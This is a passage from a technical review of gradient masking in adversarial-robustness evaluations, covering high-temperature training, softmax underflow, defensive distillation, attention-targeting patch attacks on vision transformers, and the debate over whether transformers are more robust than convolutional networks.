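| | 100 | 98.07% | 97.87% | 97.68% | 38.26% | 3.08% |
| ViT-small, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 90.78% | 0% | 0% | 31.97% | 0.53% |
| | 10 | 89.94% | 58.71% | 44.09% | 34.96% | 0.81% |
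| | 100 | 89.13% | 86.99% | 87.04% | 31.84% | 0.53% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 0% | 19.19% | 0.45% |
| | 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 0.02% | 39.79% | 0.54% |
| | 100 | 95.15% | 94.29% | 84.63% | 35.43% | 2.95% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 74.58% | 0% | 0% | 11.26% | 0.48% |
| | 10 | 78.21% | 0.29% | 0.04% | 15.33% | 0.31% |
| | 100 | 77.14% | 73.65% | 54.22% | 22.83% | 1.04% |

The paper lists 37.32% for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under the Carlini-Wagner attack at τ = 100, but the thesis's appendix gives that figure for τ = 150.

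On CIFAR-10, PGD-20 changed the τ = 100 transformer's prediction on only 0.2% of the test images. Square Attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 3.08%, almost 95 percentage points lower than under PGD-20. Its true robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 3.08%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under Square Attack was 0.53% at both τ = 1 and τ = 100, so the higher temperature provided no measurable protection.

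Neither PGD's 97.87% nor the Carlini-Wagner attack's 38.26% is a good estimate of the model's true robustness. The Carlini-Wagner attack is too weak to measure a defended model, because it left even the undefended τ = 1 transformer with 31.69% accuracy, whereas PGD reduced that model's accuracy to 0%.

### Why the gradients could vanish

Xuan and colleagues attacked every model at τ = 1 and argue that the attack gradients are therefore "not attenuated" and reflect the model's true sensitivity. That would follow if the logits were the same size at every training temperature, but training at a high temperature encourages larger logits.

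The training loss depends on the logits z only through z/τ. If the last layer's weights and biases in a network trained at τ = 1 are multiplied by 100, the new network's loss at τ = 100 equals the original's loss at τ = 1. Training at τ = 100 therefore favours logits about 100 times larger, and setting τ back to 1 leaves them at that size.

The 32-bit underflow threshold λ is about 103, so at τ = 100 the actual output gap passes λ once the gap in z/τ exceeds 1.03. With ten classes and equal wrong logits, this corresponds to a training probability of only 24% for the true class. The necessary probability is 78% at τ = 30 and 99.97% at τ = 10. The true class's probability rounds to 1 at a much smaller gap, which at τ = 10 corresponds to a training probability of about 42%.

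These thresholds fit the transformer's results. At τ = 100, almost every correctly classified image should have an output gap above λ, and PGD failed on almost every image. At τ = 10, only the most confident predictions should have a gap that large, and PGD did better, especially on CIFAR-100, where the model's lower clean accuracy suggests that it is less confident.

The ResNet-50 gained almost nothing at τ = 10, perhaps because of how Xuan and colleagues trained it, though they did not test this. Dividing the logits by τ also shrinks the training gradient. They trained the transformer with Adam, which largely cancels this effect by dividing each gradient by its recent size. They trained the ResNet-50 with stochastic gradient descent, which does not cancel it, so that model's logits may have grown more slowly.

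Underflow at the output softmax remains an inference. Xuan and colleagues plotted the logits of some images before and after the attack, but they did not report output gaps across the test set or count zero gradients. Another of Yang's tests gives some indirect evidence for larger logits in the ResNet-50. He ran the original form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no per-pixel limit and minimises the size of the change plus a constant (fixed at 0.01) times a logit margin. Larger logits have the same effect as a larger constant, because both give more weight to changing the answer and less to keeping the change small. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack fell from 19.09% at τ = 1 to 0.53% at τ = 100, as expected if its logits were larger, but the transformer's rose from 58.63% to 69.74%.

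### The explanation in the paper

Later in the paper, Xuan and colleagues write that the gradient's strength is "also small" at high temperatures, which is hard to reconcile with their view that it is not attenuated. A small gradient alone would not stop PGD anyway. In their plots, the logits barely change after the attack at high temperatures, as one would expect if most gradient entries were exactly zero, because PGD would then hardly move the image.

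They also argue that the attack lacks a clear direction because high-temperature training places an image's features about equally far from all the wrong classes. The gradient, they say, then points towards all of those classes at once and contains little push away from the true class. In exact arithmetic, however, that push always equals the combined pull towards the wrong classes. It disappears only when p_y rounds to 1, so the effect they describe here is a rounding error.

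Equal distances would not necessarily defeat PGD, because following a gradient that weights every wrong class equally still lowers the true class's logit relative to their average. Xuan and colleagues mapped the distances for all the models to the same range before comparing them, so their measurements do not establish equal weights. The softmax at τ = 1 depends on the original scale. If two wrong logits differ by 5, one class gets about 148 times the weight of the other.

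The Carlini-Wagner results on the transformer also suggest that high temperature blocked gradients mainly at the output softmax. That attack normally uses the margin loss, which bypasses the output softmax but not the attention heads. From τ = 1 to τ = 100, accuracy under Carlini-Wagner rose by 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 and barely changed on CIFAR-100, while accuracy under PGD rose by 98 and 87 points. If temperature had mainly blocked gradients inside the transformer, the Carlini-Wagner attack should have weakened much more.

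### Why a targeted attack keeps its gradient

An untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to produce a chosen class t. With cross-entropy, the untargeted attack raises −log p_y and the targeted attack lowers −log p_t. *S⁴ST* (2024), a study of targeted attacks that transfer between models, gives the gradient of the targeted loss in a form equivalent to

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) = (p_t - 1)\,\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{i \neq t} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

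Suppose the model is almost certain of the true class. Then p_y is close to 1 and every other probability, including p_t, is close to 0, which leaves

$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) \approx \nabla_x(z_y - z_t).$$

The coefficients are close to 1 and −1 however large the output gap is, and rounding p_y to 1 and p_t to 0 hardly changes them. The targeted gradient vanishes only as p_t approaches 1, after the attack has succeeded, whereas the untargeted gradient vanishes as p_y approaches 1, which is where an attack on a confident, correct model begins.

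Yu and colleagues break the gradient of a targeted attack that has not yet succeeded into steps between neighbouring classes in the model's ranking, from the top class down to the target. For ordinary cross-entropy, the coefficient of each step is the total probability of the classes ranked above it. With ten classes this is at least 0.1, so none of these steps can underflow.

Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their models are not robust to targeted attacks, though they give no figures. They attribute this to the attack no longer having to approach every wrong class at once, but a simpler explanation, which follows from the formula, is that the targeted gradient never vanished. The lack of targeted robustness also undermines their claim of robustness to untargeted attacks, because any image that a targeted attack pushes into a wrong class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack.

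They try to separate the two cases by classing the difference of logits ratio and FAB, both parts of AutoAttack, as targeted in effect, because these methods select a wrong class as the target. That may describe how the methods work, but robust accuracy depends on whether an adversarial example exists within the budget, not on how the attacker finds it.

### Defensive distillation

Temperature had already misled evaluators almost a decade earlier. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains one network at a high temperature T. Its output probabilities then serve as labels for a second network of the same design, also trained at T. According to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), the defender then sets the temperature back to 1 so that the second network makes more confident predictions. Xuan and colleagues lowered the temperature in the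 same way but trained on the ordinary labels.

In Papernot and colleagues' tests on MNIST, an existing attack succeeded 91% of the time at temperature T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner found that distillation had weakened the attacks, but the network was still easy to fool. The sum of the logits' absolute values for each image averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. In most cases, the wrong classes' probabilities were so small that 32-bit arithmetic stored them as zero, and the gradient became zero too.

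Carlini and Wagner's three new attacks, which used the logits directly, produced the chosen wrong class on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation between the temperature and the average size of the change needed to fool the network (ρ = −0.05). At T = 100, the attacks needed somewhat larger changes than on an ordinary network. The average Euclidean distance for randomly chosen target classes rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have made the networks slightly harder to attack, but by far less than the earlier tests suggested.

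They also attacked an undefended network and tested the resulting images on the distilled one. When the images made the undefended network very confident in its wrong answer, nearly all of them also fooled the distilled network.

An older targeted attack, which used cross-entropy with the L-BFGS optimiser, also failed on distilled networks, although in exact arithmetic its gradient should have survived. It probably failed because of the order of the calculation. If software computes p_t first and stores it as zero, taking the logarithm gives an infinite loss and no usable gradient. Computing the logarithm and the softmax together avoids this. Carlini and Wagner could repair the attack by using a logit-based loss or by dividing the logits by T. Dividing by T did not fix the single-step fast gradient sign method, and they could not explain why.

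In their shorter 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner also ran their modified version of Papernot's attack on an ordinary network. It succeeded on 86% of images, compared with 96.4% on the distilled network. They had tuned the attack to the distilled network, so the comparison was not entirely fair, but it provided no evidence that distillation had helped.

### Text transformers

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of logit size more directly, using a text transformer. They trained DeBERTa in the ordinary way to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then scaled up its logits at test time. This made the model extremely confident without changing any of its answers. Its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

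To undo the effect, they chose a temperature that made the model's probabilities fit a set of labelled reviews. They then searched for adversarial examples at that temperature and tested them on the original overconfident model, whose accuracy returned to 17.82%. TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring how the output probabilities change, so extreme confidence can also mislead attacks that rely on probabilities rather than gradients.

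Raina and colleagues then trained the same kind of model at high temperatures. At a temperature of 100, its logits covered a wider range than after ordinary training. For a model trained at 200, accuracy under three attacks was 56.6% to 67.2% without recalibration and 26.8% to 35.2% with it, compared with 18.8% to 21.4% for a model trained at a temperature of 1. They regard the remaining gain as genuine, although a better attack might reduce it further. The gain was also inconsistent, since training at a higher temperature made the model less robust on a collection of news articles when they used the full training set.

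### Temperature in adversarial training

Xuan and colleagues also added a temperature to adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They divided the logits by τ in the loss on clean images but left the loss on attacked images unchanged. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 42.63% at τ = 1, 40.95% at τ = 10 and 49.16% at τ = 70.

They call these results preliminary and report only PGD-20, so the gain of 6.5 points at τ = 70 could be real or come from masking. Complete masking seems less likely than in the earlier experiment because the loss on attacked images still uses the full logits. That loss is very high for confident wrong answers, which should limit how large the logits become.

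### Runs that would identify the cause

Square Attack has already shown that the high-temperature transformer is not robust. Further runs on the saved models could show whether the output softmax is responsible:

- Record the output logit gap and the share of zero gradient entries for every test image. If underflow is the cause, nearly all the images that PGD failed to change at τ = 100 should have gaps above λ and gradients of zero.
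- Repeat PGD-20 with the logits divided by the training temperature, or with a rescaled loss such as MIFPE. Robust accuracy should fall close to zero.
- Run PGD on the margin loss, with enough steps to reduce the τ = 1 transformer to about 0%, and use the same settings at τ = 100.
- Run targeted cross-entropy against each wrong class and count an image as robust only if every attempt fails.
- Repeat the untargeted attack in 64-bit arithmetic, where λ is about 744. This should restore the wrong classes' gradients for most images at τ = 10, but perhaps not for the most confident ones at τ = 100.

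If PGD still failed with rescaled logits and with the margin loss, the output softmax could not fully explain the failure, and the attention heads would be the next component to examine.

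## Patch attacks and saturated attention

An attack on a vision transformer can avoid the output softmax by using the margin loss, but its gradient still passes through a softmax in every attention head. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argued that ordinary attacks therefore miss much of what an attacker can do by redirecting attention. They studied adversarial patches, small squares that replace part of an image and can contain any pixel values. When they added a loss that acts directly on the attention logits, the attack found patches that PGD on cross-entropy had missed. Small attention gradients could plausibly explain why PGD missed them, but adding momentum to PGD closed much of the gap without any attention loss.

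### Two routes through an attention head

Let X be the matrix of tokens entering an attention head, with one token per row, and let W_V be the matrix that turns tokens into values. The head's output is

$$H(X) = A(X)\,X\,W_V,$$

where A(X) is the matrix of attention weights. X appears both inside A(X) and outside it, so by the product rule a small change dX changes the output by

$$dH = A\,(dX)\,W_V + (dA)\,X\,W_V.$$

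The term with dX is the value route, where the content of the tokens changes while the attention weights stay fixed. The term with dA is the weight route, where the head redistributes its attention over tokens with fixed content.

A patch that covers exactly one token, p, changes only that token on entry to the first layer. Let a_ij be the weight that token i gives to token j, b_ij the attention logit behind it, v_j the value of token j, and o_i the output for token i. For any token i other than p, the derivative of the softmax gives

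$$do_i = a_{ip}\,dv_p + a_{ip}\,(v_p - o_i)\,db_{ip}.$$

Both terms contain a_ip, which is close to zero if the head is saturated on some other token. The patch then has almost no influence on o_i by either route. A large enough rise in b_ip would still switch the head's attention to the patch, but the gradient at the starting point barely reflects this. If the head is already saturated on the patch, o_i is almost equal to v_p, so the gradient through the weight route is close to zero, but the patch can still change o_i through its value.

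When a route closes in this way, the residual connections and the unsaturated heads largely determine the signs that PGD follows.

### Measuring the weight route

To compare the routes, Lovisotto and colleagues divided the weight term by the value term, leaving out W_V, and took the median over tokens and heads, first for a single image and six layers. In five image classifiers, the medians ranged from 0.027 to 0.066, so the weight route's gradient was typically about 20 times smaller than the value route's. They concluded that PGD treats the attention weights as effectively constant.

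Their supplement repeats the measurement on 100 images and up to 12 layers. The medians in the first eight layers of the classifiers were similar, at 0.027 to 0.080, but in the last layer they ranged from 0.10 to 0.47. The factor of 20 therefore fairly describes only the early and middle layers. In the last layer of two small models, ViT-T and ViT-S, the weight route was almost half as strong as the value route.

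These figures do not establish that the heads were saturated. The gradient through the attention weights is also small when the tokens have similar values or when the attention logits respond little to the input. Lovisotto and colleagues did not report logit gaps, and a median gives little information about the few heads that might matter most to an attacker. Taken literally, their formula gives the effect of raising every entry of X by the same amount, which is not how a patch changes an image. A 20-fold difference between gradients is also far too small to make floating-point arithmetic store the smaller one as zero, so this problem is different from underflow.

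They also used random tokens to test how easily an attacker could redirect attention, searching for the smallest change to one token that made at least 95% of the queries give it a weight of 0.99 or more. The necessary change became smaller as the query and key matrices grew in magnitude, as the number of dimensions increased, and as the tokens' average moved away from zero. Trained transformers have query and key matrices of large magnitude. In the first layer of one model, DeiT-B, the product of the two could stretch a vector by a factor of up to 175, compared with 0.8 before training. Such large matrices also tend to widen the gaps between attention logits, which can make the gradient of attention small.

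### Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, rewards a patch for raising the attention logits that the other tokens' queries give it. For head h in layer l, with n queries, the loss is

$$L^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j b^{hl}_{jp}.$$

The attack combines the losses L^{hl} across heads and layers with a smooth maximum (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials) and adds the result to the cross-entropy. A variant uses only the class token's query. The derivative of L^{hl} with respect to each b_jp is 1/n, no matter how saturated the softmax is.

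Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a similar aim in *Patch-Fool*, but summed the attention weights a_jp themselves. The derivative of a_jp with respect to its own logit is a_jp(1 − a_jp), which is close to zero when the patch receives almost no attention, as a patch in an unimportant part of the image usually does at the start. The gradient of Patch-Fool's loss is therefore small for the heads that most need to change and concentrated on those that already give the patch some weight.

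To compare the losses, Lovisotto and colleagues used Patch-Fool's loss in their own attack, with a fixed patch position and with PGD plus momentum in place of the original optimiser. Under this attack, accuracy was 17.5% for ViT-B, the base-size vision transformer, and 52.9% for DeiT-B. With cross-entropy alone, also with momentum, it was 3.1% and 16.8%. The attention term in Patch-Fool's loss seems to have interfered with the attack. A small gradient cannot fully explain the difference, because a term that was merely too small to matter would have left accuracy close to the cross-entropy result.

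In Fu and colleagues' tests, a one-patch attack using only the cross-entropy loss reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 22.12%. Simply adding the attention loss weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 63.46%. When they removed the part of the update in which the two losses conflicted, accuracy fell to 18.95%. A loss on the attention weights can therefore strengthen the attack slightly, provided it does not conflict with the classification loss.

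Applying an attention loss before the softmax isn't enough to make it work either. Attention-Fool first rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of one. Without this step, adding the loss left ViT-B at about 80% accuracy, compared with 13.5% for cross-entropy alone. Lovisotto and colleagues think the losses from different heads were no longer comparable. The smooth maximum may have made this worse, because its gradient is a softmax over heads and layers, in which a single head with very large logits can receive nearly all the weight. The choice of layer matters too. The loss left 39.1% accuracy when it targeted only ViT-B's second layer, even with momentum.

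### One patch on ImageNet

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner, which covers exactly one token. The patch takes up 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image and 0.17% of the 384 × 384 images that some models use. PGD ran for 250 steps. DeiT models have essentially the same architecture as ViT but were trained on ImageNet alone with strong data augmentation. The table gives robust accuracy, and its Attention-Fool results are for the class-token version.

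| Model | Clean | PGD | PGD + Attention-Fool | PGD with momentum | Momentum + Attention-Fool | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | – | 49.0% | – | 70.8% |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 49.8% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% | 65.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
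| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% | 57.3% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% | 71.2% |

PGD on cross-entropy clearly overestimated robustness. Attention-Fool lowered accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6% on ViT-B and from 31.2% to 13.0% on ViT-B-384. But adding momentum to PGD without the attention loss lowered accuracy almost as far, to 3.1% and 13.2%, and on the DeiT models momentum lowered it much more than the attention loss did.

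Momentum averages the gradients from successive steps and does nothing specific to attention, so much of plain PGD's failure seems to be an ordinary optimisation problem. Momentum might still indirectly help the attack use the gradient through the attention weights, because averaging preserves a small contribution with a steady direction while larger, fluctuating ones cancel out. Lovisotto and colleagues did not test this. A direct test would keep the cross-entropy loss and enlarge the gradient that flows back through the attention weights.

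When added to an attack that already used momentum, Attention-Fool lowered accuracy by another 11.3 points on ViT-B-384, 3.7 on DeiT-B and 3.0 on ViT-B. The 1.1-point difference on DeiT-B-384 is too small to mean much with 1,000 images. The version of the loss that uses all the queries weakened the attack on DeiT-B, leaving accuracy at 19.3%, compared with 16.8% for momentum alone.

The benefit of the class-token loss also largely disappeared in targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class. On ViT-B, adding the loss reduced the success rate of plain PGD from 30.0% to 19.5%, and raised that of PGD with momentum only from 42.7% to 43.6%. Weak gradients through the attention weights should hamper targeted attacks as well. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that the two losses need a different balance in targeted attacks, because these minimise the cross-entropy, which cannot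 fall below zero. Some of the untargeted gain may also have come from the output softmax, whose gradient shrinks for an untargeted attack on a confident model but not for a targeted one. Running the untargeted attack with the margin loss would show how much of the gain came from the output softmax.

Random search left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, far more than PGD did. Evaluators often suspect masking when a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, which is how Square Attack exposed the transformer trained at high temperature. That comparison would have missed the masking here, because even a patch this small has 768 values to search, and a gradient that misses part of the model's weakness can still guide the search far better than random trials.

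### Detection transformers

Attention-Fool had a larger effect on DETR, an object detector in which a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features and a transformer finds the objects. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch near the top left corner of each of 100 images from COCO, a standard object detection dataset, to make the detector report only background. The attention loss targeted one of at least 625 tokens in the first transformer layer. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for how well the detector finds and labels objects, and ignored boxes that mostly overlapped the patch. The table shows the results for a 64 × 64 patch. The "dilated" versions produce a finer grid of features.

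| Convolutional part of DETR | Clean | Cross-entropy | Both losses | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| ResNet-50, dilated | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 | 15.03 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |
| ResNet-101, dilated | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 | 10.18 |

A patch covering less than 0.64% of the image stopped both ResNet-101 versions of DETR from finding most objects elsewhere in the image. At this patch size, the attention loss alone beat cross-entropy on all four detectors. With a 48 × 48 patch, it beat cross-entropy only on the ResNet-101 versions.

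Lovisotto and colleagues then replaced the targeted token's key with the one from the clean image and left the rest of the attack in place. The mAP recovered to between 48.9 and 56.6 for patches made with both losses, but stayed between 17.5 and 39.0 for patches made with cross-entropy alone. Adding the attention loss therefore produced patches that lowered mAP through the attention weights, a weakness that cross-entropy alone had largely left unexploited. This is stronger evidence than the ImageNet results, where the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

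However, it does not support the 20-to-1 ratio as the explanation. In DETR's first transformer layer, which Attention-Fool targeted, the median ratio was about 0.2, the highest of the model's six layers. But the median covers all tokens, and the single token under attack may have behaved differently.

### From patches to whole images

A patch can change one token much more than an attack with an ordinary per-pixel budget, so results from one setting may not hold in the other. Fu and colleagues saw little change in a DeiT's attention maps under PGD at ε = 0.003. Either the attention was stable at that budget or PGD failed to find a perturbation that would change it.

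Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, provide some evidence about whole-image changes. They attacked detection transformers with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Their loss measures how far the attention logits of tokens on detected objects are from a chosen target, such as all logits being equal. It has no detection term, so it avoids the conflict between terms seen in Patch-Fool. On DETR with a ResNet-50, the attack reduced mAP from 42.1 to 0.97, while random noise of the same size reduced it only to 39.9.

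Applying the same loss to the attention weights after the softmax reduced mAP only to 7.96. With a different target, which reverses the order of the logits, mAP fell to 1.28 when the loss was applied before the softmax and to 7.45 when it was applied after. This supports the claim that a loss on attention logits is easier to optimise than one on attention weights. But the gradient through the softmax was still good enough for the attack to remove over 80% of the detector's mAP in ten steps.

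The results also suggest that any masking of ordinary attacks was modest in this setting. The strongest earlier attack, AFOG, which uses a loss on the detector's output, left the same DETR at 4.1 mAP with the same budget and number of steps. An evaluator who relied on AFOG would have overestimated the detector's mAP under attack by about three points, but would still have concluded that the detector was not robust. On a detector with a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, AFOG was slightly stronger than the attention attack, leaving 3.9 mAP compared with 3.98. None of these detectors had adversarial training, so the comparison does not show how the two kinds of attack would perform against a defended model.

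### Transformers and convolutional networks

Lovisotto and colleagues believed that earlier work had overestimated transformers' robustness. By then, researchers had been arguing for about a year over whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) found that vision transformers withstand small perturbations better than convolutional networks. At ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, a ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the convolutional networks kept at most 21.6%. At ε = 0.01, accuracy fell to zero for almost every model. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) reached a similar conclusion using 1,000 ImageNet images.

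*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) concluded that transformers pre-trained on enough data are at least as robust as ResNets, both to attacks and to natural changes such as blur and noise. The PGD attack it used was weak. The attack let each pixel change by at most one brightness level, in eight steps of an eighth of a level each, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

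Shao and colleagues considered whether their attacks had failed. They showed that PGD's loss levelled off as they added steps, and at a much lower value for the transformer than for a ResNet-18. This does not rule out a failed attack, because the loss can also level off at a low value when an attack keeps missing one route through the model. They also showed that robust accuracy fell to zero at larger perturbation budgets, which rules out complete masking but not partial masking.

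In their comparison of attacks, PGD overestimated robustness. At ε = 0.003, ViT-S/16 kept 24.6% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD but only 6.0% under AutoAttack. The transformer was still more robust than the convolutional networks, all of which were below 1%.

Certified accuracy is better evidence for their side. It is the share of images for which a mathematical guarantee rules out any successful attack within a given distance. Gradient masking cannot inflate this figure because the guarantee does not depend on an attack. Shao and colleagues put a noise-removing network in front of each classifier and averaged the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the image. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for a ResNet-50. The radius limits the total size of the change, not the change to each pixel, and the guarantee applies to the whole system rather than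 the classifier alone. Shao and colleagues also found the noise-removing network harder to train for the ResNet.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) raised the main objection in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, which was that earlier comparisons had mixed models of different sizes and training methods. They compared DeiT-S with a ResNet-50 of similar size and clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S had only slightly higher accuracy under attack at ε = 0.001 (22.1% against 17.8%), and both models fell to zero at ε = 4/255.

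After adversarial training, DeiT-S had 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the ResNet-50 had 26.41%. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU activation function with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use, raised its accuracy to 35.51%. Shao and colleagues replied that they had compared models tuned separately by their developers because a single training recipe can favour one type of model.

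In Bai and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD for both DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 with GELU. If gradient masking from saturated attention had weakened PGD much more than AutoAttack, the gap should have been larger for the transformer. But the comparison would miss a problem that weakened AutoAttack's gradient attacks as much as PGD.

Whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust to patches depends on the attack and on training. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained both types of model the same way and attacked them with plain cross-entropy for 10,000 steps. One patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and a ResNet-50 on 30.6%. The patch also drew the transformer's attention to itself, although the loss had no attention term. A long enough ordinary attack can therefore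 find at least part of the weakness that Attention-Fool targets.

Bai and colleagues used a different attack, which chooses patches from a dictionary of textures, and initially found the opposite. Four patches left DeiT-S with 47.7% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 19.7%. Training the ResNet with two of the transformer's data augmentation methods raised its accuracy to 52.4%. One of these methods, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another, which prepares the model well for patch attacks.

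The strength and position of the patch also matter. When Fu and colleagues limited the change within one patch to 8/255, DeiT-S was more robust than a ResNet-50 (66.8% against 51.2% accuracy), but it was less robust at 128/255 (14.5% against 24.6%). Moving Lovisotto and colleagues' patch from the corner to the centre reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD with momentum from 49.0% to 31.1%, but changed the accuracy of most of the transformers little. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reported success rates from 40% to over 99% for realistic patches on different vision transformers, and linked the differences to pre-training.

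Later work has also not shown that one architecture is clearly more robust to small changes across the whole image. According to the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024), one large comparison on ImageNet found ConvNeXt most robust to per-pixel attacks and ViT more robust to types of attack not used in training. Both did best with a few convolutional layers at the input. Shao and colleagues had found that convolutional layers make transformers less robust, while *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) found that they help, at least under FGSM.

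In *EasyRobust* (2025), after adversarial training, a ViT-S/16 beat a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.3 points under AutoAttack at 4/255. The broadest comparison, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), covers 40 pretrained models adapted to six small datasets with adversarial training. Convolutional networks with supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best across attacks and natural corruptions.

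Reviewers still disagree about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) accepts that early claims for transformers often rested on unfair comparisons. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) rates transformers as generally more robust but considers the best convolutional networks comparable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) chose two transformers and two convolutional networks as examples of high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers. Many of these recent comparisons rely on AutoAttack, so gradient masking inside the attention heads, if common, would bias them in favour of transformers.

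## The claim that attention underflow weakens attacks

Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, claim to have found gradient masking inside the attention heads. They argue that exponentials in the attention softmaxes underflow to zero, that PGD then follows a false gradient, and that shrinking the attention logits fixes the attack. They therefore attribute the masking to floating-point arithmetic rather than to saturation, the cause Lovisotto and colleagues had proposed. Shrinking the logits does lower accuracy under attack, but that accuracy is for a model whose attention they have changed.

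### The conjecture and the logit gaps

Jain and Dutta start from Yu and Xu's work on the output softmax. They reason that if underflow there can weaken an attack, the effect should be stronger in a vision transformer, because it has a softmax in every attention block and errors in the middle of the network would be magnified. They conjecture that these softmaxes make vision transformers "inherently vulnerable to the gradient masking effect".

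As evidence, they plotted the attention logit gap Δ in three of the 12 blocks of a normally trained ViT-B/16. The images came from ImageNet-100, which contains 100 randomly selected classes of ImageNet's 1,000. The gaps reach roughly 40 in block 1, 200 in block 6 and 1,000 in block 12.

The underflow threshold λ is about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic. A gap of 40 is too small to turn the second-largest weight into zero, although smaller weights might still underflow. Some gaps in block 6 and the largest in block 12 exceed the threshold. In half precision, where λ is about 16.6, all three blocks would be affected. Jain and Dutta do not state which format they used or what share of the gaps exceeded its threshold.

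*When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) provides separate evidence that attention weights underflow in practice. It examined transformers with ALiBi, which lowers each attention logit in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, and confirmed underflow in pretrained models. Preventing underflow left every metric unchanged. The paper suggests that underflow may matter more during training, because a weight of exactly zero passes back no gradient. Jain and Dutta allege much the same problem for attacks, which also depend on the backward pass.

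### Scaling the attention logits by hand

To test the conjecture, Jain and Dutta multiplied the attention logits in every block by a scaling factor s:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{s\,QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

They applied this to ViT-B/16 models trained with PGD adversarial training and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training. The attack was PGD with 100 steps (PGD-100) and ε = 8/255.

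| s | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-100 | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.71% | 66.78% | 61.03% | 31.78% |
| 1 (original) | 87.43% | 61.10% | 62.47% | 30.01% |
| 0.1 | 87.22% | 60.87% | 62.04% | 28.12% |
| 0.01 | 87.01% | 59.43% | 61.79% | 28.01% |
| 0.001 | 86.79% | 60.14% | 61.42% | 27.76% |
| 0.0001 | 86.23% | 60.23% | 61.13% | 28.45% |

The best factor lowered accuracy under PGD by 1.67 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.25 points on CIFAR-100. Setting s = 10 had a more striking effect on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points while accuracy under PGD rose by 5.7. Enlarging the attention logits after training is unlikely to have made the model truly more robust, so it more likely hid useful gradients from PGD. This is good evidence that large attention logits can mask gradients, but saturation would produce the same result as underflow.

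The results for the smaller factors fit the underflow explanation less well. If this model's gaps resembled those in the histograms, s = 0.1 would shrink even a gap of 1,000 to 100, just below the 32-bit λ, and should remove most of the underflow. Yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 0.23 points at s = 0.1 and by another 1.44 at s = 0.01. On CIFAR-100, however, most of the drop occurred by s = 0.1.

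### Adaptive Attention Scaling

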